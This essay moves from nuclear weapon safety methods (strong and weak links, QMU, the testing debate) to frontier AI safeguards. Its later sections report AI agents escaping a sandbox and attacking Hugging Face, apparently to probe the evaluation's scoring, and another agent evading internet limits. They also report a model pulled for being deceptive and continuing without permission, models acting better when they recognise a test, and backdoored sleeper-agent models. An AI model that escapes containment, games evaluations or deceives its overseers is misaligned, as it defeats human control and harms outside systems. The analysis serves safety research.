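*Isolation* means putting the electrical parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out energy from any source, whether lightning, a broken cable or a charred board.

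*Incompatibility* concerns the openings in that barrier, which are needed to let power in when somebody intends to use the weapon. Switches called strong links keep the openings closed unless they receive signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One switch requires coded information from an operator, and the other requires motion that matches the weapon's intended flight.

*Inoperability* covers accidents severe enough to defeat the barrier or the strong links. Designers include a *weak link*, a part that is essential for detonation and fails permanently under milder conditions, such as a lower temperature. In a worsening fire, the weapon should therefore become unable to detonate before its other protections fail.

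In a fire, the designers only need the weak link to fail before the strong links do. They can check this in a furnace, because a material's melting point is the same in every fire, so they do not have to predict how the fire starts, how hot it gets or how long it lasts. Sandia calls safety "assured" when it depends on independent features that require the fewest specific assumptions about the accident.

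Designers still have to assume that the weak and strong links will experience much the same heat, so they place the links close together. Sandia also warns its engineers that a less severe accident can be more hazardous than a very severe one. A fierce fire may quickly destroy everything needed for a detonation, whereas a slower, uneven one might damage parts in the wrong order.

The system also does not stop the conventional explosive from detonating on impact, as it did at Palomares. The committee's panel estimated that such a blast could contaminate about 100 square kilometres with plutonium, compared with roughly one square kilometre for a fire. In 1990 there was still no numerical limit on this risk. Less sensitive explosives reduce the risk but are heavier for the same energy. In 1983 the Navy decided against them for a new submarine missile, mainly to preserve its range.

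### One in a million

In March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. Before anyone gives the signal to launch, the chance may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any single accident.

Nobody could demonstrate the accident limit by staging accidents. To be 95 per cent confident that a probability is below one in a million, engineers need *n* trials without a failure, where

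(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives an *n* of about three million. Each trial would crash or burn a complete weapon, and the result would apply only to accidents like those in the trials.

Sandia instead calculated the figure from the failure rates of individual strong links. Showing that a single strong link fails less than once in 1,000 accidents takes about 3,000 trials, or fewer if analysis supplies part of the evidence. The panel accepted that one strong link met this standard over a very broad range of accidents. If two links fail independently, both fail in less than one in a million accidents. A shared weakness would make the true rate much higher, which is a good reason to make the two links respond to different kinds of signal. The links could still share a manufacturing fault or be crushed by the same blow.

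The panel considered the numbers useful for comparing designs, but said it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that a weapon met them in all contingencies. The panel preferred to look for the largest sources of risk and remove them.

Engineers still run full-scale crash tests. In August 2026 Sandia reported its second and last crash test of a new truck for carrying nuclear weapons. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how rockets drove the truck, with mock weapons inside, into a barrier. The engineers plan to use the data to build a simulation of many other crashes. The simulation will depend on data from two real crashes and on how well its equations describe the others, whereas the weak link's protection depends much less on the details of a crash.

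### What the Drell panel found

In May 1990, Energy Department officials told the Senate that all American warheads were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim in their testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The House Armed Services Committee then asked the physicist Sidney Drell to lead a review with John Foster and Charles Townes.

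Their most important technical finding concerned a simplification in the models. Until the late 1980s, computers could simulate the start of an accidental detonation in only two dimensions, so the models assumed a symmetry that real accidents rarely have. Computers at least a hundred times more powerful then made more realistic three-dimensional calculations possible, which showed that the older models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. The House Armed Services Committee panel concluded that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously estimated.

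The designers knew they were leaving out a dimension, so this was a known unknown. They did not know how much the omission mattered, or that for some weapons the error was on the dangerous side. Their earlier confidence had rested partly on a calculation they could not check.

The panel was also troubled by how long known problems had gone unfixed. Weapons with Sandia's safety system entered the stockpile in 1977, but by the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had it. People had been raising concerns since 1974 about one older missile that bombers carried on runway alert. An engine fire or a crash by another aircraft could reach it there. The Pentagon took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concerns became public. As at Fukushima, those responsible had not taken a cheap temporary precaution while a warning was unresolved.

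The panel recommended "red teams" to search each weapon for overlooked dangers. Their members would not have worked on the weapon, and they could take an unresolved dispute as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The burden of proof would be on those who claimed the weapon was safe. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the panel's specific concerns had been resolved by 1995, partly because the military retired older weapons. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, which makes this assessment somewhat more credible.

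### Margins and uncertainties

Simple physics is less help in showing that a weapon will work, because a long chain of events has to go right. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the directors of the three laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy each year to say whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether test explosions need to resume. To support these judgements, the laboratories began developing a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU) in 2001. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, endorsed QMU as its principal method, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO.

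Analysts divide the weapon's operation into *gates*, steps that each have to succeed before the next can begin. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) uses a petrol engine as an example. Below a certain spark energy the fuel does not ignite, and above it the engine gets nearly full power. Because a small drop in energy near this threshold can stop the engine, analysts want to know how far the spark's energy is from it.

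If *V* is the expected spark energy and *T* the energy needed for ignition, the margin is

*M* = *V* − *T*

The uncertainty *U* is the amount by which *V* might be lower than expected plus the amount by which *T* might be higher. If *M*/*U* is greater than 1, the engine should fire even when both errors are at their worst.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spark delivers 50 units of energy and ignition needs 30, each uncertain by 5. Then *M* is 20, *U* is 10 and the ratio is 2. Now suppose that corrosion in the wiring wastes 22 units and nobody has included it in the calculation. The spark delivers only 28 units, so the engine does not fire, but the calculated ratio is still 2.

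| Engine | Calculated *M* | *U* | Calculated *M*/*U* | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first analysed | 20 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| After more precise measurements | 20 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| With a stronger spark | 30 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Measuring the listed quantities more precisely raises the ratio most, even though it doesn't change the engine. A stronger spark raises the ratio less, but the engine now probably fires. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a design that has room for surprises from one where analysts have closely studied the known uncertainties. Best-estimate reactor calculations have the same weakness.

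The ratio needed also depends on the pattern of errors. If they follow a bell curve and *U* is one standard deviation, a ratio of 3 gives better than 99.8 per cent assurance. (Eardley and colleagues subtract *U* from the margin first, so their figure is 2.) If large errors are more common than in a bell curve, the ratio has to be much higher. Eardley and colleagues describe this excess of large errors as the everyday chance that something is simply broken.

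### What the reviewers concluded

Eardley and colleagues belonged to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They called the method highly promising but unfinished. For most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied, the ratio was between 2 and 10. In one weapon the analysis revealed a component with too little margin, and designers changed it, which slightly reduced the margin elsewhere. The reviewers noticed that the laboratories spent much more of their briefings on reducing uncertainties than on increasing margins. The engine example suggests that this was the wrong emphasis for guarding against omissions, though changing a tested design can introduce new ones.

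Eardley and colleagues write that the process cannot eliminate the possibility of having "missed a failure mode entirely". But they also say that worry about unknown unknowns should not stall the programme, because that worry can be used to reject anything short of new test explosions. They thought that by 2005 designers understood nearly everything about these weapons at least qualitatively, and were more worried that this understanding would be lost when the older designers retired.

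They also proposed a way to measure how often the experts had been wrong. They put the number of US tests at nearly 1,200 and estimated from informal conversations that about 24 had confounded the people who planned them, as Bravo did. That gives

24 / 1,200 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. They recommended that a historian from outside the weapons programme make a proper count and publish it. They thought 2 per cent probably overstated the risk for stockpile weapons, which designers had tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones, and that it was acceptable anyway, since the systems for delivering the weapons were less reliable.

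Using past surprises to estimate future ones is sensible, but the experts who made those forecasts had recent test results to learn from. Their successors have never seen a test, and the weapons they assess are older than any their predecessors tested. The 2 per cent could therefore be too low as well as too high.

Using a second weapon protects against a fault in a single weapon, but not against a fault shared by the whole type. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009) illustrates this with two invented stockpiles. In the first, loose manufacturing means that only 90 per cent of the weapons work. In the second, the weapons are nearly identical, and gaps in scientific knowledge leave a 90 per cent chance that all of them work and a 10 per cent chance that none do. Using two weapons instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 90 to 99 per cent in the first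 stockpile, but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second.

An omitted effect usually creates the second kind of risk, because it is present in every weapon of the type. Building more of them then provides no protection, though keeping several different types may.

The National Academies' committee judged QMU sound and valuable and recommended expanding its use. But it found that the list of gates was incomplete and that a few ratios could not convey everything an assessor needed to know. The laboratories' programs left out some physical effects that scientists had recognised as potentially important, and might leave out others that nobody had recognised. The laboratories wanted the ratio to be well above 1, which leaves some room for an omission.

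The programs also contained four adjustable numbers, called knobs, which analysts set so that the results matched old tests. The committee described these as the largest gap in scientific understanding of how the weapons explode. If a program omits an effect that was present in the old explosions, adjusting a knob may compensate for the omission and conceal it, so the program reproduces those tests for the wrong reason. Its predictions remain good while the weapons stay close to what designers tested, but become less reliable as parts age or manufacturers change materials. The committee knew of no clear way to measure how close a new case was to the old ones without relying heavily on expert judgement.

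### Surveillance and ageing plutonium

Technicians can look for some omissions by dismantling weapons from the stockpile, where they may find corrosion or a crack that no model included. Sandia can test many of its components in large enough numbers to use ordinary statistics. Repeated assessments also show whether a margin is shrinking. As the National Academies point out, designers can track *M*/*U* as the gas in a weapon's gas bottle ages and replace the bottle in time.

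Surveillance shows the condition of a part, but analysts still need simulation to work out how that condition would affect an explosion. Surveillance works best for changes that inspectors know to look for or can see.

Plutonium was a particular worry because nobody had any that was very old. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.14 per cent of it decays in 50 years. But each decay knocks many atoms out of place, as neutrons did in Windscale's graphite, and leaves a helium atom in the metal. Researchers can speed up the damage by adding plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years. If it makes up 5 per cent of a sample, decays occur about 15 times as often, and the sample accumulates roughly 60 years of damage in four years.

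The shortcut does not speed up the return of displaced atoms to their places or the movement of helium through the metal, which happen at rates that depend on temperature and time. An accelerated sample may therefore differ from one that has aged naturally for 60 years, so researchers compare the two where they can. These experiments can reveal a change in the metal that nobody predicted, but only if researchers measure the property that changes.

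In 2005 Eardley and colleagues listed a database of ageing experiments among the measures needed within a year. In a 2006 review, JASON accepted that the plutonium parts in most weapon types should last at least a century. In 2019 the group was less comfortable and called for a renewed research programme. It also called for the government to restart production of the parts as soon as it could, in case the plutonium aged worse than expected.

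### Whether to test again

When test explosions stopped, according to Eardley and colleagues, some people thought that no amount of other research could replace them. Others thought it would be enough to rebuild each weapon exactly as it was first built, but this proved impossible, partly for environmental reasons. Confidence in simulation and smaller experiments grew slowly. Some critics of the effort wanted the stockpile maintained more vigorously. In a letter to the Senate, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) recalled that their earlier reports had found a "disturbing gap" between the government's stated policy on the stockpile and its actions.

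The best technical argument for a test explosion comes from the Academies' second stockpile, in which either all the weapons of a type work or none do. One successful test would show that they all work, even if the models have left something out, whereas a simulation could not. A full test is good at revealing cliff edges and shared flaws.

A test is much less useful for measuring reliability. If 10 per cent of the weapons are faulty at random, one successful test reveals almost nothing about the fault rate. Eardley and colleagues thought that the record of underground tests could not become broad enough for confident statistics even if testing resumed. A success would also apply only to one type of weapon at its present age, so the government would have to keep testing to keep the benefit.

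The other objection is that rival countries could gain more from renewed testing than the United States would. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expected rivals to follow an American return to full tests and use their own tests to catch up. The United States has results from more than 1,000 tests, whereas China has acknowledged 45, so China would probably learn more from each new explosion. As far as is publicly known, the directors of the American laboratories have never told the government that it needed to resume testing to certify the stockpile.

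In late October 2025 President Trump nevertheless ordered the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department ruled out a return to multi-megaton atmospheric tests like Mike, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). His superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators in March that the administration had not decided what form a testing programme would take, but he did not rule out underground explosions. Reuters' *State Dept*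 (2026) adds that he accused Russia and China of testing underground, which both deny and some experts question, and called the resulting American disadvantage "intolerable".

DiNanno was arguing for parity and did not claim that any American weapon had a suspected flaw, so evidence about QMU hardly bears on his case. Designers would not necessarily learn the most about their own stockpile from a test chosen to match a rival's. Russia has said it would take countermeasures if the United States tested, and its foreign ministry repeated this on 24 September 2026, according to Shorouk News' *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة*.

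On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the allegations against China. In a decoupled explosion, a large underground cavity muffles the shock that reaches seismometers. Better detection would help establish whether other countries are testing this way, and DiNanno's argument depends on the claim that they are.

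## Nuclear safeguards applied to frontier AI

American weapon designers have worked without test explosions since 1992. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can run their systems as often as they like before release, but they understand them much less well than weapon designers understand weapons. They first train a model to predict text, then reward it for completing tasks, a step known as reinforcement learning (RL). Training sets billions of internal numbers that no engineer chose. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that developers therefore lack a "complete, first-principles blueprint" of the result. Reactor designers had incomplete equations, but AI developers have hardly any for how a trained system will behave, so their safeguards have to work without them.

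Most research that compares AI with nuclear technology covers subjects other than engineering safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many drew on arms races, treaties and international agencies. Studies of nuclear safety regulation were a relatively new category. But AI developers have adopted several of these engineering safeguards, and some had their first serious trials in 2026.

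### Sandboxes and the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from outside systems.

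The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

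Developers build sandboxes because they think an agent might do harm outside one, so escape from a sandbox was a known unknown. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) had also listed collusion between AI systems among seven general ways in which safety techniques might fail. Dung and Mai were thinking mainly of systems that supervise one another, but the evaluation's designers could have inferred that agents might work together in other settings too.

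The containment building at Three Mile Island held against a hydrogen burn that nobody had planned for, because its strength did not depend on the cause of the pressure. Unlike steam, an AI agent in a sandbox can try hundreds of escape routes and build on whatever partly works. The sandbox's strength therefore depends on the skill of the model inside it, which developers are trying to increase. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends treating language models as possible adversaries and borrowing defences from fields that deal with human adversaries.

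OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three nested barriers: the sandbox, a virtual machine around it, and a perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a better test than most nuclear barriers had, because engineers could not melt a core to see whether the containment would hold. But it only tests the barriers against existing models, and the next model may be better at breaking out.

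The rebuilding did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training of its most capable models. It now thinks that frontier training should have no live internet access. This separation is AI's closest equivalent to the empty land around a reactor, but it protects people only while the model stays where it is. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model's internal numbers has no direct nuclear parallel, since anyone with a copy can run the model anywhere.

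OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software inspects a model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

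An agent behaving suspiciously could therefore keep running for up to an hour. An hour's delay would have been too long at Chernobyl but short enough at Windscale, where more than 40 hours passed between the second heating and the first clear sign of trouble. The attack on Hugging Face took about two days, so a pause within an hour could have prevented most of it if the software had detected it.

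### What a smaller step can reveal

Developers also scale up in stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies typically plan to evaluate models during training, before release and after release. OpenAI's November post describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by its own employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

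One of these stages revealed unforeseen problems, much as Hanford's pilot reactor did with plutonium-240. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, and that they encountered failures the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

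The company attributes the problem partly to persistence, because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. With invented numbers, suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that actions are independent. The chance of at least one harmful action in a task is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of actions. It is 1 per cent for a task of 100 actions and 63 per cent for one of 10,000. A tester who runs short tasks may see nothing wrong, even though the model is the same. Hanford's builders had a similar problem when they planned their steps by power, because xenon's effect depended on neutron flux. An AI company that plans its steps by the size of the model, or by the number of people using it, could miss an effect that depends on how long each task lasts. It could also miss one that depends on how many agents run together, and nobody would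 have seen 1,200 agents sharing messages in a test of one.

It is harder to know whether a small model shows what a large one will do. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller-scale training to study behaviour and check its safeguards. This approach is useful only if at least some of what matters appears at the smaller scale.

The published evidence is mixed on whether small models can be used to predict how larger ones will behave. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an accurate forecast of how well the finished model would predict text, based on runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing. But the same report describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Average error at predicting text seems to change smoothly with model size, as decay heat does with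 reactor power. Safety, however, depends mostly on particular abilities and habits, and particular abilities can switch between improving and worsening as models get larger.

A newer model can also behave worse than the one before it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to an interview reproduced in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission. A forecast based on GPT-6 Astra's results would have failed, but testing at the pre-release stage caught the change.

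Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, may be a better guide to the finished model than small models are. A checkpoint is an earlier state of the same system, so it avoids the choice reactor engineers faced between a scale model that was too short and one with too much wall for its volume. OpenAI proposes using checkpoints to attack its own sandboxes. But developers have no way to calculate how much more training a model can take before it becomes dangerous, whereas the crew loading a reactor could calculate how many fuel tubes remained before criticality.

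### Margins without a known failure point

Engineers can measure a safety margin only if they know roughly where the system fails. AI developers have mostly set thresholds instead, which are capability levels that require stronger protections. A threshold can include a margin if it is set well below the dangerous level, but this requires knowing where that level is and what units to measure it in.

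Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, recently suggested a unit. They proposed that companies agree limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. For a text of *n* tokens,

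perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight candidates. Lower is better.

Perplexity changes smoothly, so developers can forecast it. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values would be hard to compare between laboratories, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a reserve of perplexity that seems large enough could fail to guard against capabilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

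For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would look at whether people can still monitor the model. This is a more useful measure because monitoring is itself a safeguard. OpenAI says monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a developer could in principle stop while its monitors still caught nearly everything. The developer would have to estimate how much the monitors missed, for example by planting known faults.

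Another possible unit is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and by then one model had reached at least 16 hours. Above that level, a developer cannot use it to tell whether a new model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last. The radiation meter on Rongerik had the same problem after Castle Bravo, when it reached the top of its scale while the danger was still increasing. METR could add longer tasks, but someone would have to devise each one and measure how long people take to do it.

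Measurement alone would not settle how large a margin should be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks people accept, and that designers should aim for 0.1. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with estimating the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no society has set such limits for AI and that companies have set their own instead. They write mainly about military uses, but the point applies more widely. Altman and Brockman agree that society should decide how far AI may go, but their proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

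Keeping a margin can also weaken a company's competitive position. OpenAI says that its pause did so, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic, one of its main rivals, delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but they would not stop a company from using up the margin later, as reactor owners did when better instruments let them run their reactors at higher power. Hatz cites a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety could increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

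### Layers that may share a weakness

OpenAI says it relies on defence in depth, with four layers of protection. During training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, it depends more on *alignment* (training the model to act as people intend) and on controls in the surrounding software.

Dung and Mai ask how much such layering reduces risk. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques all fail under exactly the same conditions, the probability is still 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

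The truth probably lies in between, and a small overlap is enough to spoil most of the benefit. Suppose that one condition, which occurs 1 per cent of the time, defeats every technique. Otherwise each fails independently, at a rate that keeps its total probability of failure at 0.1. That rate is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 0.091, so with *n* techniques the probability of harm is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091ⁿ

| Techniques | Independent | One shared condition (1%) | Fully shared |
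|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

With the shared condition, ten techniques are hardly better than three, and a hundred million times worse than ten independent ones. A developer in this position would gain much more by making the shared condition rarer than by adding an eleventh technique.

Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The most common techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, and a technique that replaces the human raters with an AI system. Both could fail if a model learns early on to pretend to be aligned, and both depend on answers being substantially easier to judge than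 to produce.

A 2024 experiment shows that this overlap can occur. Hubinger and colleagues, whose work Dung and Mai cite, trained a hidden fault into models that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers then applied three standard safety techniques, including training on deliberately difficult prompts. Even together, these did not reliably remove the fault.

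Dung and Mai find more promise in combining two techniques. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *representation engineering*, researchers find and adjust the internal patterns associated with a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai say each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, but their table lists both as vulnerable when a model learns something from its safety training other than what its developers intended. If that happened 1 per cent of the time and defeated both, the pair would do no better than the middle column.

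Dung and Mai describe their comparison as only a first attempt. They filled in the table by reasoning instead of experiment, and their text and table disagree in places. They also left out monitoring and other outside controls, which they expect to be valuable because these work differently. Reactor analysts can estimate common-cause failures from maintenance records, but AI developers have few records of that kind.

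Developers can still protect the independence their safety layers have. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the software that grades the model during training also saw that reasoning, the model might learn to leave such signs out, and one training mistake would weaken two layers. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Sandia's engineers followed a similar principle when they made two strong links respond to different signals. However, OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Defenders from the same family as the models they guard may have the same blind spots.

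### Safety cases

The *safety case* comes more directly from the nuclear industry than any other safeguard borrowed for AI. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it for AI and describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

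Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the form of the safety case but little of its substance. In established industries, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards early and change the design to deal with them. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy, when the model already exists. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because they passed a final test. An argument written after the fact can become "paper safety", a document that justifies what the developer had already decided.

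Their criticism is fair for much of the early literature, though some of the difference comes from the technology. An engine designer can predict roughly what strengthening a fan blade will change, but an AI developer who alters the training data has to train and test the model to find out. AI developers therefore have to rely on late testing more than engineers would like, and more thorough paperwork would not change that.

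Touzet and colleagues raise the separate problem that a safety case can argue that a system is safe without listing the ways it could cause harm or estimating how likely they are. They would add a risk model that does both. This model would be even less complete than a reactor's PRA, because people use general-purpose AI for almost anything.

OpenAI moved some way towards the critics in September 2026. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The case would thus begin during development. Its guidelines cover the following points, among others:

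- Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their test environment.
- They should keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- They should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example if it generated training data or graded other models.
- A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

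Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give named people the authority to stop a run and a reason to do so, a combination that was missing at Fukushima and Chernobyl.

The proposal covers RL training but not the use of models inside the company or by the public. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The people who can veto a run work for OpenAI, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the company's safety decisions. thezvi thought that the guidelines might not be enough, but that following them fully would put the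 industry "miles ahead" of where it is now.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Touzet and colleagues describe, is a stricter model. It aims to keep submarine hulls watertight and ensure that a flooded boat can recover. Inspectors certify a submarine only on evidence that somebody else can verify, such as test results and records of where materials came from, so they do not accept probability estimates. The programme keeps design, control of materials, and fabrication and testing independent enough to check one another. AI developers could copy this separation of powers and the unalterable records, but they have less evidence comparable to a measured hull strength. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least provide reviewers from outside the company under review.

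### Missing bounds and recognised tests

Physicists ruled out atmospheric ignition by comparing the energy that hot air could gain with the energy it would inevitably lose. No known law limits the harm an AI system could do in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to argue that a system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Dung and Mai accept that this was true of AI systems from 2010, so a rule against building anything more capable would set a valid limit on harm. But it would give up nearly all the benefits, and few developers would obey it. The argument gets weaker with each new generation of models, because it depends on tests of what the model cannot do.

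A model may behave differently in those tests than in use, whereas graphite stores the same energy whether or not anyone is measuring it. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised that they were being tested. Good behaviour in an evaluation may therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

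Test recognition can greatly weaken the statistical evidence. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of one failure in 1,000 uses, as with Sandia's strong links. But if a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 trials count, and they support a limit of one in 100. If it recognises every test, the trials support no limit. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would track how often models recognise tests and stop a run if the rate exceeds a set level. That would help, though a developer may not notice if a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

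A PRA would require a list of everything that might go wrong with a language model. Gutfraind and Bier accept that nobody can write one, and conclude that developers should rely less on lists. They point to a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields, many of which can be used without listing possible failures or estimating how often each would happen. For example, a developer can design software to hand over to a person whenever something unusual happens, separate users from sensitive data, or release a system gradually. In one trial, reviewers went through the catalogue for a project to reduce false statements by a language model. They judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The developers had already considered or used another 31 per cent.

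That was a single project with modest stakes, and one of the catalogue's advocates took part in the trial. Some of the strategies also rely on assumptions. For example, software can hand over to a person only if it detects that something is unusual. Still, the general approach has good nuclear precedents, such as the weak link that fails in any sufficiently hot fire and the portable pumps that American plants bought after Fukushima.

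Defenders of the nuclear comparison can also point out that the first reactor builders had no mature theory either. In 1943 nobody had measured most of the relevant cross-sections, and the operators of the pilot pile at Oak Ridge had no calibrated way to measure reactivity. Hanford's reactors worked anyway because somebody had insisted on spare capacity. AI developers could reasonably do the same without waiting for a theory of how models work. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

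The early builders did not know about xenon, but there was a fixed limit to the neutrons it could absorb. Every poison, leak and thick tube wall also reduced the same reserve of reactivity, which the builders could measure in a single unit. Reserve added because of a dispute about tube walls could therefore also offset xenon. AI developers have not yet found a single quantity that they could hold in reserve against deception, escape and misuse.
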